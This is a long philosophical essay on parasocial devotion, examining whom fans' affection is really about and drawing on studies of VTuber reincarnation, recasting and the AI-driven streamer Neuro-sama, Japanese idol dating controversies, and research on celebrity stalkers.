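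Suppose a comedian who is so shy that strangers exhaust her plays a loud woman who adores company. If a fan's affection were about whoever best matched his beliefs, it would be about some other woman who really is loud and sociable, and she might live in a country he has never visited. Grau quotes a joke by the philosopher David Cockburn against this idea. If a father doesn't know his son well, his beliefs may match some other boy better, and his distress when his own son suffers would then always be misplaced.

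By Evans's standard, the fan's affection is about the shy comedian, because her performances caused most of what he believes about her, including the false parts. If he learns the truth, he will probably say that he was wrong about her, which makes sense only if he was thinking of her all along. If she had turned out to be cruel instead of shy, he might have stopped loving her, but that wouldn't show that he had loved a fiction.

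It is harder to say whom a fan cares about when an impostor takes over the persona, because the fan's care can then reach someone other than the person it is about. Suppose a cartoonist who never shows her face posts three strips a week about her life for five years, about 780 in all. A stranger then steals the account and continues in the same style, and nobody notices. A month later the thief posts a strip about a broken wrist, and a reader who has followed from the beginning sends his sympathy. The thief receives it, but the reader's concern is about the cartoonist, who drew all but about 13 of the strips he has seen.

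A reader who joined after the theft and never looked at the archive is in a different position, because everything he knows comes from the thief. Evans described a similar case. A young man nicknamed Turnip leaves a town, and fifty years later a hermit arrives whom the old people mistake for him. They are wrong to call the hermit Turnip. But "Turnip" becomes the hermit's name if they die having told the younger townspeople little about the original man, though it may remain the original man's name if they passed on plenty of stories about him.

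For a reader who had followed the strip for five years before the theft, the change doesn't happen on a particular day. After five more years, the thief will have drawn half of the strips, but the reader may remember the early ones best. Evans left "dominant" vague, according to the University of Washington notes, and for a long time the reader's feelings may be partly about the cartoonist and partly about the thief. His reaction to news of the theft would be better evidence than a count of the strips. He cared about the cartoonist if he wants to know what happened to her, but he was attached to the strips if he shrugs because they are as good as ever. Virtual streaming provides real versions of this test, since a company can in principle give an avatar to a new performer.

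A team can also create most of a celebrity's public image. For example, a singer's staff might write her posts. One of them, whose dog has just died, writes movingly about the loss under the singer's name, although the singer has never owned a dog. Thousands of fans send condolences. The staff writer is the one grieving, but the fans feel sorry for the singer. They picture her face, and they know her from years of songs and interviews. Their sympathy is about her, but it is mistaken because she did not lose a dog.

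Evans's rule starts to give odd results as a team supplies more of fans' picture of a singer. In *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*, published in an undergraduate journal, Yang (2017) imagines a young writer who invents the life of an author called "J.D. Salinger", unaware that a real one exists. A publisher sells the book as fact, and it becomes the main source of what the public believes about Salinger. Evans's rule seems to imply that people who mention Salinger are now talking about the young writer, which is plainly wrong. Yang prefers Michael Devitt's theory, in which people tie a name to its bearer by using it while directly perceiving him, and others then borrow the name from them. If this theory were extended to fans, their devotion would be about the singer as long as it traced back to her face or voice, however few of the words were hers.

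Some accounts have no single person behind them. The Philosophers' Magazine notes that even national parks and company brands seem to have personalities online, thanks to clever marketing staff. If six employees take turns writing the posts, a follower's fondness for "the park" is not about any one of them, and it is fair to say that he loves a fiction. He can still hope that whoever writes the jokes earns a decent wage, but that wish is *de dicto*, meaning it is about whoever fits the description rather than a particular person.

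### The right person and the wrong help

Even when a fan's devotion is about a real woman, it may do her no good. The object of care is the individual whom the care is about, while its guidance is the information the carer uses to decide what to do for her. When an aunt sends pralines to a nephew with a nut allergy, her care is about him, but she is acting on wrong information.

It takes very little for a fan's thoughts to be about the right person. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans argued that to think about something, one must be able to distinguish it from everything else. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, objects that this is far too strict. Students who hear one sentence about David Hume in a lecture can use his name, and on Evans's view some of them might refer to Hume in their essays without being able to think about him. Sainsbury doubts that anyone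 could tell those essays from the others. If he is right, a person can start thinking about a streamer as soon as he learns her name. A regular viewer would probably meet Evans's requirement too, because Evans accepts recognizing someone as a way of distinguishing them.

Good guidance is much harder to get. Evans divided the users of a name into producers, who have dealings with its bearer, and consumers, who rely on what the producers pass on. The streamer's sister is a producer, who can notice that the streamer has stopped eating properly and ask why. Fans see the streamer on screen, so they aren't pure consumers, but they depend on what the streamer or other people tell them about anything that happens off the air.

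The shy comedian's fans can therefore care about the right woman and still let the persona guide how they treat her. Suppose they hear that she is having a bad week and gather outside her hotel to cheer her up. The loud woman she plays would be delighted, but the comedian has to get past two hundred strangers to reach her room, and her week gets worse. The fans' concern could be completely sincere, and stronger concern would only have drawn a larger crowd.

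Friends can also mistake a persona for the person behind it, but they usually find out. Earp (2023), in *How can you love someone you don't know?*, points out that affection for someone close by adjusts to what the person does, whereas a pop album sounds the same however often a fan plays it. A streamer changes more than an album does. Viewers who see her four evenings a week can respond to a new joke or haircut, but they are responding only to changes in what she shows them.

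Love that aims at someone's good can also be misguided. In *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, Stern and Watts discuss philosophers who deny that love should have this aim, because they fear that the lover will paternalistically override what the beloved wants. Stern and Watts think love can aim at the beloved's good without being overbearing, and they draw on Kierkegaard to explain how. A fan has particular reason to be careful, because his idea of what would be good for a star may come from a character she plays.

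### Keeping strong feelings for people one knows

The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine recommends avoiding parasocial bonds as far as possible and keeping our strongest emotions and most determined actions for people we can reasonably claim to know something about, and who will feel more than "confusion or panic" in return. This advice applies to anger as much as love. For example, hundreds of strangers may attack someone they don't know over a single post while guessing at the rest of that person's life.

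This advice doesn't depend on the idea that fans love fictions. The angry strangers may have invented most of what they believe about their target, but their anger is about a real person, who reads the messages. The sceptic's better point is that people who know very little about someone are likely to do the wrong thing, and strong feelings make them more likely to act.

However, how much a person needs to know depends on what he means to do. He can hope a stranger is well while knowing almost nothing about her, but he needs to know far more to judge whether she should give up her career. The condition about what the other person feels in return also seems too strict for private feelings, since people can care about a trapped miner who never hears of them. It is more reasonable for actions that reach the other person, because a long, passionate letter from a stranger can frighten whoever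 opens it, whatever the writer intended.

A man who has watched a streamer for six years knows enough about her to want her life to go well, and to send a short, kind message when she announces that she wants to stop streaming, but not enough to tell her what to do.

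## What happens when performer and persona are separated

When a streamer who shows her own face quits, her persona goes with her, so her viewers' sadness doesn't show whether they miss her or the persona. With VTubers, the performer and persona can be separated. A company often owns the avatar, the character's name and the channel, but it doesn't own the performer's voice or sense of humour. The performer can leave and start again behind a new avatar, or the company can hire someone else to play the old one. Software can also play a character that has never had a human performer.

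The table imagines three viewers, each attached to only one thing, and gives what one would expect each of them to do.

| What he is attached to | The performer returns behind a new avatar | A new performer takes over the old avatar | Software plays the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The performer | Follows her | Stops watching | Finds nobody to be attached to |
| The persona | Stays away | Keeps watching if the imitation is good | Can become attached |
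| The community around the channel | Goes where the other fans go | Stays if the others stay | Can become attached |

Real viewers are probably attached to more than one of these, and real departures usually change several things at once.

### The same performer behind a new avatar

Companies rarely give a popular avatar to a new performer. They usually retire it, and the performer may later return behind another one, which fans call "reincarnation". *Understanding the Consequences of VTuber Reincarnation* (Wei and Tyson, 2026) examined 12 cases in which the old persona retired between 2021 and 2025. Each retired persona had at least 200,000 followers, and the largest had 4.7 million. All but one had belonged to Hololive or Nijisanji, two big Japanese agencies.

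To see where the viewers went, Wei and Tyson gathered records of 728,604 YouTube streams by 1,972 VTubers, including about 4.5 billion chat messages and payments. They compared the last 30 days of each old persona with the first 30 days of the new one, and lengthened either period if it held fewer than 20 streams. A payer was anyone who spent money on the VTuber during a period, for instance on a monthly membership or a highlighted message.

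The number of payers fell in all 12 cases, by 76.3% on average. Viewers fell by 42.8% and chat messages by 33.4%, though two performers had slightly busier chats than before. Of the people who had paid under the old persona, 13.13% paid under the new one, another quarter turned up without paying, and 61.19% did not turn up at all. Among regular viewers who hadn't been paying, 60.55% did not turn up, so people who had spent money on a VTuber were about as likely to follow the performer as those who hadn't.

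Wei and Tyson think that a performer's departure makes viewers discover what they were attached to. On their account, fans of the performer follow her, while fans of the persona drift away because it no longer exists. But a fan might be missing from the new channel's records for several other reasons, so the records don't establish that about four in ten paying fans were attached to the performer and six in ten to the persona.

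A fan who didn't follow a performer to her new persona may not have known where to go. Performers often sign agreements that forbid them to link the new persona to the old one, so fans have to recognise a voice or pick up hints on forums. Among the paying fans who did follow, only about 51% were there for the first stream, and 14% still hadn't arrived after ten streams. The comparison covers only roughly the first month of the new persona, so it counts a fan who found her in the third month as lost. It also counts fans as lost if they came back under a different account, or if they watched without sending a message or payment, since the records contain nothing else.

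Some viewers would have left anyway. Wei and Tyson did not control for normal monthly turnover, and they acknowledge that they had no industry-wide baseline. If the two periods were four months apart, an ordinary channel would lose 11% of its paying viewers between them at a monthly loss of 3%, and 34% at a monthly loss of 10%.

Turnover is a weaker explanation for the 76.3% fall in the number of payers, because a healthy channel also gains new ones. However, the "before" figure comes from the persona's last month. Where fans knew that the VTuber was leaving, it may be higher than normal because they had one last chance to give her money.

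Wei and Tyson found that 65.02% of the lost payers took up no other VTuber, while 20.4% moved to someone at the same agency and about 15% went elsewhere. The 65.02% may reflect the loyalty that Frankfurt describes, in which no substitute will do, but it also includes any fans who already watched other VTubers and kept watching them.

To check for this, the researchers measured how active these people were afterwards. The payers attended about 11 fewer streams than before, a drop of half. But each retired VTuber had given at least 20 streams during the first period, so the missing 11 could all have been hers. A fan who had watched 11 of her streams and 11 by others, then kept watching only the others, would show the same drop. The evidence on spending is clearer, since nearly all of these payers spent less and most stopped spending altogether.

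The performers still faced harassment on their new channels. Wei and Tyson flagged harassing messages with OpenAI's moderation software and found that the share of chat messages that were harassing rose by 67.7% on average. The chats had also shrunk by a third, so the number of harassing messages per stream probably rose by much less, perhaps 12% if the two averages can be combined. Of the people who sent harassing messages on the new channels, 37.2% had also harassed the old persona, and 41.4% had watched her without harassing her.

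The researchers suggest that a feeling of betrayal turned supporters into attackers. That probably happened in some cases, but a viewer who had never sent an abusive message before was not necessarily a supporter. Of the 1,200 flagged messages the researchers read, 68.8% had nothing to do with the reincarnation. In 10.7%, the sender blamed the performer for abandoning the old persona or hurting its fans, and one called her a coward for running away. Someone who writes this knows that a real woman was behind the old avatar and is now behind the new one, and is angry at her for no longer being the old persona.

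### Grieving for someone who is alive

To learn how viewers felt about losing a persona, Lee and colleagues read 1,293 Reddit posts and 12,362 comments, written over nearly three years, about two VTubers who had left the agency Hololive. Kiryu Coco gave her fans about three weeks' notice, and roughly half a million people watched her farewell stream in July 2021. The agency ended Uruha Rushia's contract with immediate effect in February 2022, soon after a dating rumour. She gave no farewell, and her videos disappeared from public view.

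Fans wrote about crying, losing sleep and feeling as though a relative had died, though many pointed out that both performers were alive. Some knew about the performers' new personas and still grieved. In several discussions, fans said they had gradually stopped watching the new persona because it was "not the same". They missed the old kind of content and the joint streams with other Hololive performers, even when the personality behind the new avatar seemed identical.

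Lee et al. conclude that a performer's colleagues and viewers help make her persona, so she can't rebuild it alone. This is another reason to be cautious about interpreting the 61.19% who did not follow their VTuber. A fan could be devoted to a performer and still find her new streams disappointing without her old friends.

Even people who had seldom watched Coco said her departure made them cry. The researchers think casual viewers felt the loss because they saw her as part of a Hololive family. Casual viewers who post about a retirement are probably not typical, but for these viewers the group may have mattered more than Coco herself.

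Other fans looked for a replacement. Some asked for similar VTubers, and the most common substitute was the performer's own new persona. This puts the performer in an odd position, because a fan who turns to her as the nearest thing to Rushia is treating the woman he listened to for years as a stand-in for a character she used to play.

Many fans also worried about the performer. Rushia's performer had shown signs of stress before the agency ended her contract, and many people thought first of her mental health. One wrote, "I just want to know she's okay." Concern about Coco's performer was much rarer, probably because fans had been able to hear from her for weeks before she left.

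Fans' worry faded much faster than their sadness. Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of a post expressing concern fell by about 7% a day, which would halve them in ten days. For posts about Rushia, the odds of sadness fell by about 0.3% a day, which would take eight months to halve them. Fans who still post about a retired VTuber after a year are probably the saddest, so the true difference may be smaller. But the researchers attribute much of the fall in concern to fans learning, through the new persona, that the performer was well. Fans then had less reason to worry about the performer, but they had still lost Rushia.

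### A different performer behind the same avatar

*More Kawaii than a Real-Person Live Streamer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 21 people in China who had watched VTubers at least weekly for over a year. Most thought it would not matter if the company replaced the performer behind their favourite VTuber. Some cared mainly about the quality of the show, which they saw as a team's work, and thought a more skilled performer might improve it. One compared successive performers to the stages of a single character's life.

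Some viewers preferred not to know about the performer at all, since knowing could spoil the persona they enjoyed. One expected to be disappointed, and perhaps to stop watching, if the performer was less cute than her avatar. Another described a fan who dug up a photograph that a performer hadn't posted, didn't like how she looked and never watched her again.

Yet all 21 said they would accept a new performer only if they could confirm that the company had treated the original one fairly. The interviewers had asked them to think about cases of mistreatment, which may have prompted some of this concern, and objecting to an imaginary injustice requires no sacrifice. Still, a viewer who cared only about the persona would have no reason to ask what had happened to the woman who used to play it.

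Lu and colleagues also noticed that viewers drawn to the avatar wanted the VTuber to stay in character. Viewers who thought of her as a friend cared less about consistency and more about the personality that came through, including stories from the performer's own life.

Two recastings in 2019 provoked much more anger than one would expect from these interviews. One involved Kizuna AI, the character who started the VTuber trend in 2016. She is a cheerful girl who claims to be an artificial intelligence, but a performer, Nozomi Kasuga, provided her voice and movements. In spring 2019, Activ8, the company behind the character, released a series of comic videos in which she split into four copies. Kasuga seems to have voiced them all at first, but other women had taken over two of them by the end of the series, and a Chinese-speaking version followed in the summer. Suan (2021) recounts in *Performing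 Virtual YouTubers* that fans began to fear the company was pushing Kasuga out.

Morrissy (2019), in *Chinese Kizuna Ai Fans Revolt Amid Rumors that the Original Voice Actress*, reported that Kizuna AI's original voice was appearing less often and that one of the newer voices had appeared in a commercial. From 6 August, Kizuna AI's channel on the Chinese video site Bilibili lost about 100,000 of its nearly one million subscribers in just over a week. But two new videos on 6 August had also shown her with a facial expression borrowed from pornographic manga, and fans complained that this disrespected her original character. Some of those who left may therefore have been defending the persona, while others were defending Kasuga, the original voice actress.

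Fans' complaints about the new voices also mixed concern over how the company treated Kasuga with concern over what they had paid for. According to Suan, they thought the company was betraying the woman who had built the character's success, and they resented paying for events and then finding one of the new performers there. A fan could easily make both complaints, and probably wouldn't separate them.

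The copies kept the same face and costume at first, so viewers could compare the performances closely. The new performers had to imitate the manner Kasuga had established for the company's avatar, such as leaning forward with her hands out, but their own gestures sometimes showed. Suan found the new performers less spontaneous. As an example of Kasuga's quickness, he describes a stream during the pandemic in which a viewer asked Kizuna AI to wash his hands for him. Kasuga told him to wash his own, then returned to the character's sweet voice to explain why handwashing mattered.

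Activ8 gradually turned two of the copies into separate characters with their own designs and channel. In 2020, a new company took over Kizuna AI, publicly acknowledged Kasuga as the character's main performer and made her an adviser. Suan says the anger then largely died down. Morrissy (2021), in *Kizuna Ai Insists Her Voice Actor Was Never Changed in Recent Video*, describes Kizuna AI continuing the joke by telling viewers, in mock outrage, that there was nobody behind her and that her voice had always been the same.

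Around the time of the controversy, Kasuga had started a channel where she showed her own face. Fans supported her, but Suan thinks it was clear that she was not Kizuna AI by herself. She no longer had the avatar, the animators or the scriptwriters. Viewers could notice that something was missing both when another woman played Kizuna AI and when Kasuga appeared without the character.

The other recasting was at Game Club Project, a Japanese channel with four characters. In April 2019, its four performers accused Unlimited, the company that ran it, of overworking them and of sexual harassment. Unlimited said it had reached an agreement with them, and the channel resumed. Viewers then noticed that two characters, Miria and Haruto, sounded different. Tokyo Otaku Mode, an anime retailer that also publishes news, reports that the channel lost 30,000 subscribers and that other VTubers cancelled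 joint appearances.

According to the VTuber reference site Bacharu, Unlimited's representative apologised on 17 July for the delay in announcing the change and said the other two performers would be replaced in September. The channel kept losing subscribers, stopped posting in March 2020 and announced its retirement that December. Lu and colleagues attribute its end to a viewer boycott.

Viewers may have left because they missed the old voices, or because they refused to support a company that had mistreated its performers. The subscriber figures can't separate these motives because the company changed the voices soon after the accusations. Lu and colleagues mention that when a performer for another VTuber group, ReVdol, resigned for personal reasons, viewers mostly supported her choice and accepted a replacement. They give no audience figures for that case, but it suggests that viewers'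 reaction to a new voice depends partly on what happened to the old performer.

### A character with no performer

Neuro-sama is a VTuber whose words come from a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. Her developer, known as Vedal, sometimes appears on stream and talks with her. In *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 of her fans, interviewed 12 and compared her chat logs with those of two human VTubers.

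Nearly all the Neuro-sama fans in the survey were fond of her (99%) and found her streams comforting (98%). Most were pleased when she did well (94%), and over half felt sad when she had technical trouble. These were keen fans, as the researchers recruited mainly through fan groups and offered plush toys of her as prizes, and more than half of the respondents watched almost every day. The survey shows that people can form a strong bond with a persona that no human is performing, but not how common such feelings are among her viewers.

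They knew what she was. When asked to describe their relationship with her, with more than one answer allowed, 72% called her a technical project by excellent developers, 70% a virtual friend, and 69% an "electronic daughter" who needed care and interaction. Only 45% agreed that she was a program to be tested and explored.

Some fans saw the lack of a performer as an advantage. One said that Neuro-sama never breaks character because there is no human behind her who might. Ye and colleagues conclude that her fans find her authentic because she is consistent, whereas fans of human VTubers are always aware of a possible gap between performer and character.

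But Neuro-sama has changed. Longtime viewers described upgrades to her intelligence, personality and voice. One saw these as a sign of growth, and another said that the core of her was still there. Fans revolted, however, when Kizuna AI and Game Club Project were given new voices. Neuro-sama's upgrades were probably more gradual, which may explain some of the difference in reaction, but it's also true that nobody lost a job because of them. If viewers objected to recasting only because the persona sounded different, they should object to the changes in Neuro-sama too.

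Neuro-sama's fans can also be attached to real people, such as Vedal and their friends in the fan community. Among fans who had paid, 81% wanted to express affection for Neuro-sama and 77% wanted to support Vedal and his work. The fans call themselves "The Swarm", after a storyline in which Neuro-sama planned to take over the world with drones, and 34% named this as the community's most important in-joke.

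Fans also take an active part in the show. In Neuro-sama's chat, questions and commands made up the largest category of messages (26%), while viewers of the two human VTubers mostly reacted to what was happening. About 85% of the paid messages to Neuro-sama tried to steer the stream in a new direction, while most paid messages to the human VTubers responded to something the performer had said or done. Some of the affection may therefore be for a game that fans play together. The comparison covers only two human VTubers and about 20 hours of streaming for each of the three, so the pattern may not hold for other VTubers.

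Fans can even feel protective of an AI character. Vedal's project has a second AI character, Evil Neuro, and many viewers were indignant on her behalf because they thought her birthday stream had received less effort than Neuro-sama's. One said the controversy had turned them into a committed fan. If the software has no experiences, the modest party hurt nobody, but the fans' sympathy could still have felt much the same as sympathy for a neglected child.

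### Enjoying the show and caring about the performer

The simplest explanation for these reactions is that many viewers are attached to the combination of a particular performer, a particular character, familiar colleagues and other fans watching. Similarly, the regulars at a pub quiz may stop going if the host leaves, the quiz moves to another pub or their team breaks up, but that doesn't mean the host, the pub or the team alone was the real attraction.

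This would explain how the same viewer could reject a new performer in the old avatar and also lose interest when the old performer came back in a new one. It also means nobody can yet say how much of the bond is with the performer, because she usually lost her colleagues along with her avatar. A better test would be a performer who changed avatars openly but stayed at the same agency and kept streaming with the same friends. If most of her paying viewers then left, they were probably attached to the old persona.

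Even that test would mainly measure what people like to watch. A man may find his friend's new band dull and skip its shows but still want her to be happy. So some of the 61.19% of payers who did not follow a performer may have cared about her, and some of the 13.13% who went on paying may only have enjoyed the show.

Viewers' wishes for the performer are better evidence of whether they care about her. Most of the fans whom Lu and colleagues interviewed would have gone on watching a character with a new performer, but all of them wanted the old performer to have been treated fairly. They did not think that their ability to enjoy the persona without her settled what the company owed her.

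Protective feelings alone are weaker evidence that a fan cares about the performer, since Neuro-sama's fans have them for a character that nobody performs. A fan of a human VTuber might also feel protective only of her character. The evidence is stronger if his feelings change when he learns something about the performer that does not affect the character. Many of Rushia's fans seem to have stopped worrying once they learned that the woman who had played her was well, although they were still sad that Rushia was gone.

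## How devotion to a persona works against the person

Some viewers harassed VTubers who came back with a new avatar. Fans can also turn on singers and actors who show their own faces. This tends to start when a star does something that suits her but conflicts with her public image.

### Who she used to be

Taylor Swift became famous as a country singer who was eager to please. In *Miss Americana*, a 2020 documentary about her career, she says people expected her to be a "nice girl," and "a nice girl doesn't force their opinions on people." In 2018 she spoke out against Marsha Blackburn, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Swift's home state of Tennessee, over Blackburn's positions on gay marriage and women's rights. According to Archer and Robb, many right-wing fans reacted angrily. They wanted her to remain the agreeable country singer even when she had political views she wanted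 to express.

Archer and Robb use the case to explain how fans can wrong a star without threatening her or lying about her. They borrow an account of friendship from the philosophers Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett, in which friends shape each other by "directing" and "interpreting". Someone whose friend takes up ballet may become interested in it too, which is directing. Someone whose friend always treats her as brave may come to think of herself as brave, which is interpreting. Between stars and fans, however, stars do most of the directing, because fans copy their interests and opinions, and fans do most of the interpreting, because a star who has never heard of a fan can't form a view of what he is like.

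Darwall's *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977) distinguishes appraisal respect, or admiration for someone's merits, from recognition respect, which means considering some fact about a person when deciding how to treat them. A fan who thinks Swift writes superb songs has appraisal respect for her. Recognition respect would mean treating her as what she legitimately presents herself as, which since 2018 has included a woman with political views. Nobody owes this recognition to a man who pretends to have a doctorate in astrophysics, but Swift presents herself legitimately, since she needs no qualification to have an opinion about a senator.

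Archer and Robb argue that withholding recognition does harm, drawing on the philosopher Hilde Lindemann's view that people's identities depend partly on the stories others tell about them. Their example is Jane, who drank and partied as a teenager but is now a responsible adult. If only her parents still treat her as a wild teenager, she can prove herself elsewhere, but if everyone does, she will have few chances to show she has changed and may stop believing it herself. A star is closer to the second situation, since millions of people may hold her to the old story and she can't persuade them one at a time. The historian Leo Braudy called the extreme case "embalming above ground". Swift says she kept playing the nice girl long into adulthood.

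The argument works well against fans who thought a singer should keep quiet about politics, but less well against those who simply thought Swift was wrong about Blackburn, because people who argue with her politics are already treating her as a person with political views. Archer and Robb accept that fans needn't respect the opinions themselves, but they don't separate the two complaints when they describe the backlash. Some of what they count as disrespect may have been loud but ordinary disagreement.

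They also limit what fans owe. A fan who dislikes the new Swift may stop listening, as long as he doesn't press her to change back. Blame also depends partly on the star's own signals. People who believed Paris Hilton's "dumb blonde" persona did her no wrong, but they should have listened once she told them it was an act. Ending the bond is much harder for the star than for the fan, who can just pay attention to something else. The former child actors Mary-Kate and Ashley Olsen gave up acting and interviews, but they still have devoted fan groups who want to know more about them.

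A fan can fail to respect someone he cares about. One man might have wanted Swift to stay out of politics because he expected her to receive threats, and another because he missed her old image as the girl with the guitar. A message from either would have added to the same pressure on her to stay silent. But if they learned that staying silent was making her miserable, only the first man would have a reason to change his mind.

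### Claims to exclusivity

In Japan, idols are singers and dancers, often in groups, whom fans support as they rise to fame. Agencies used to forbid many of them to date. In 2015 the Tokyo District Court partly upheld an agency's claim for damages, reasoning that news of a relationship could hurt an idol's image. The following year a court rejected a similar claim because having a relationship was part of the right to live as one chooses. Japan Today's *Japan idols face 'purity' pressure as romance reports spark online personal attacks* quotes the lawyer Kunitaka Kasai, who thinks almost no major agency still has such a ban and says the dispute is now "between the idol and the fans".

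Two members of the seven-man group WEST. announced in August 2026 that they had married, and one said he had also become a father. Some fans said the men should have waited until they were no longer idols. The South Korean newspaper report *38살에 장가가도 ‘죄’?* (Seoul Shinmun, 2026) says that some people demanded refunds. The headline of a Japanese column by Tokushige (2026), *｢子持ちの応援は無理｣*, quotes one complaint that it was impossible to support an idol with a child, and another blaming the group's break-up on a woman who had hinted at a relationship.

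WEST. broke up at the end of September. The Seoul Shinmun's headline attributes the breakup to attacks by fans, but the cause is uncertain. According to SETN's *日本七人男團突宣布解散！* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, two members had announced at the end of August that they were leaving, and the agency explained that the other five had different plans for their careers. Agencies have reasons to give bland explanations, so the attacks may still have been a cause.

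Someone who asks for a refund believes they didn't get something they paid for. WEST.'s fans had received their concerts and records, but some had lost an unmarried idol, or the belief that they had one. They wanted him to stay unattached and he wanted a family, so they parted over what was probably one of the happiest events of his life. A marriage is therefore a better test of care than an illness or a scandal, which hurts both the person and the persona. A fan who cares about the idol as a person may feel a pang at the news, but would probably be at least a little glad for him.

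Mana Kamioka, a sociology researcher and former idol, told Japan Today that romantic fantasy is too simple an explanation for fans' anger. In her view, fans and idols become something like a team with a shared goal, and the anger comes from the gap between the image fans formed while supporting an idol and the reality suddenly revealed. This explanation is kinder than jealousy and probably fits many fans. But a fan who is angry because an idol's marriage has damaged the shared project is still thinking about the project rather than the person.

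The anger may also look more common than it is. People post congratulations too, but negative posts spread further, and some people seem to post provocative comments to earn money from views.

Uruha Rushia's fans had paid large sums for a feeling of closeness. She was best known for role-play streams in which she talked to viewers as if she were their girlfriend, according to *Parasociality Killed the VTuber Star* (Marie, 2022). By mid-February 2022, viewers had spent about 379 million yen (US$3.2 million) on highlighted messages to her, which Anime News Network (2022) reported was the highest total in the world. That month, a private message from the male singer Mafumafu appeared on her screen during a broadcast. Mafumafu said he and Rushia had become friends through games and denied that they lived together, according to Anime News Network's *Cover Corp Addresses Harassment of hololive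 Virtual YouTuber Uruha Rushia* (2022).

Some fans said they felt betrayed and sent her vulgar messages. Cover, the company that runs Hololive, promised action against "slander and defamation" and said that she and her colleagues had suffered "harsh emotional stress", as Anime News Network reported. She then withdrew from an event because of poor health.

Cover ended Rushia's contract on 24 February for contract violations, according to Automaton's *VTuber Uruha Rushia released from hololive for contract violations*. It did not dismiss her for having a boyfriend, and it said publicly that it doesn't interfere in performers' private lives. Marie explains that Rushia had given confidential information to a gossip YouTuber while trying to answer the rumours, and argues that the harassment drove her to it. If so, fans who wanted Rushia to themselves helped to end the persona. The performer apparently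 wanted to keep playing Rushia and keep her private life private, which would have given those fans most of what they had been paying for.

Archer and Robb allow that a star's own presentation can excuse fans' mistakes about her, and it could excuse a lonely viewer for hoping. But a fan who is sold a fantasy isn't entitled to believe it, just as people who pay to see a romantic film aren't promised that the actors are single, and no amount of role play would have excused the messages.

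People sometimes blame a star's dating life for a dispute with fans that is about something else. The fan site CHOIDOT had supported the South Korean rapper T.O.P, formerly of BIGBANG, since 2006. It closed on 9 October 2026, a week after news broke that he was dating the actress Nana. The site had just called off an exhibition about his album, and many people assumed that jealous fans had pulled out. CHOIDOT rejected that explanation in The Korea Times' *What made T.O.P apologize?* (2026). Its operators complained of too few performances, too little communication, and years of publicity work that the agency had left to volunteers.

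They had planned the exhibition for 300 people. Bookings reached about a quarter of that, then fell to around 50 after cancellations. The reports don't date the bookings, so nobody can tell from these figures how many people stayed away because of Nana. The operators know their own reasons best, but they had a motive to deny jealousy, which would have made them look petty.

Their real complaint was that T.O.P's career was "ultimately only for himself" and excluded his fans. He wanted to follow his own path, while they wanted more of a say and more in return. That goes too far as a claim on how he should live, but it seems a fair complaint from people who had done an agency's work unpaid, and he and the agency both apologised. The Korea Times' *'Taken for granted'* (2026) also describes a fan who spent six months and their own money preparing a birthday café event for the singer Heo Young-saeng.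 The fan gave up after hearing of a remark by Heo that seemed dismissive, although another fan's video gave a more sympathetic picture of him. Heo had not asked for the café, but the fan evidently felt that so much work deserved some gratitude.

### Claims to access

In 2024 the American pop singer Chappell Roan spoke out about stalking, unwanted touching, and fans who contacted her friends and relatives. Fans who do these things want to be closer to her, but they override her wish to decide who touches her and who calls her family. Mel Stanfill, who studies fandom, told Rosenberg that seeing a celebrity's posts makes people think they have a closer relationship with the celebrity than they do. Stanfill also thinks that fans encourage one another until each believes that everyone agrees and the group is right.

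Stanfill and Gayle Stever both think most fans behave better than this. Stanfill calls the bad actors "only a small slice" of fandom, and Stever believes the behaviour Roan described is typical of adolescents and rare in adults. These are experts' impressions rather than counts. Researchers have better figures on the most serious cases, partly because security firms and police forces keep files on them.

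The forensic psychiatrist Park Dietz and colleagues (1991) studied people who had sent threatening or otherwise inappropriate letters to Hollywood celebrities. They compared 107 writers who went on to approach the celebrity, or tried to, with 107 who did not. Writers who had kept up the correspondence for a year or more, or who said they wanted to meet face to face, were more likely to approach. Threats made no significant difference. Screening only for hostile letters would therefore miss many of the people who turned up, including some who wrote with affection. Because the researchers chose groups of equal size, the study can't show what share of letter writers approach anyone.

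Few of those who pursue celebrities attack them. *The RECON Typology of Stalking* (Kris Mohandie, Reid Meloy and colleagues, 2006) examined 1,005 North American stalkers, just over a quarter of whom had pursued a public figure. About 2% of these had been physically violent, compared with 74% of those who stalked a current or former partner. Bodyguards and gates probably explain some of this difference. Some of the cases came from an entertainment company's security department, which would record people whom a private victim might never report. The 2% figure also doesn't measure fear, and a woman who finds the same stranger outside her house every week can suffer a good deal even if he never touches her.

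Serious mental illness is also common among those who fixate on public figures. *Stalkers and Harassers of Royalty* (James et al., 2009) found evidence of it in 83.6% of a sample of 275, drawn from 8,001 police files on people who had approached the British royal family or written to them inappropriately. A man who believes that a princess is secretly his wife has a different problem from a fan who watches too many of a singer's videos, and it would be a mistake to assume that ordinary devotion naturally leads to such a belief.

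The Celebrity Attitude Scale, which Lynn McCutcheon, Rense Lange and James Houran introduced in 2002, measures devotion by asking people how far they agree with statements about their favourite celebrity. Researchers later used it to distinguish three levels of devotion. At the lowest level, people enjoy following the celebrity and talking about them with friends. At the middle level, they feel a special personal bond with the celebrity and think about them more than they would like. At the extreme level, which researchers call "borderline-pathological", they agree, for example, that they would probably do something illegal if the celebrity asked, or would consider spending thousands of dollars on a napkin the celebrity had used.

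The scale's developers have generally put about 1% or 2% of respondents at the extreme level. Even 1% of British adults would be several hundred thousand people, while the police files on the royal family grew by only about 530 a year. Other celebrities attract pursuers too, but the gap is so large that most people at the extreme level must never pursue anyone. It is easy to agree with a strange statement in a survey, and some respondents are probably joking.

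Like the questionnaires on parasocial bonds, the scale barely measures care. One middle-level statement is that when something bad happens to the celebrity, the fan feels as if it had happened to him. This comes close to compassion, but a fan can share a celebrity's feelings without wanting to help her. The statement about breaking the law measures willingness to give the celebrity what she wants, but a fan who cared about her welfare might do better to talk her out of it. No statement on the scale would identify a fan who was furious that the celebrity had married.

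### Stories about real people

Some fans want a star to live out a story. "Shipping" means wanting two characters, or the actors who play them, to become a couple, and real-person fiction is invented stories about living people, often romances. Reading such a story needn't harm anyone, since a reader can enjoy it while knowing it is invented, and the people in it may never find out it exists.

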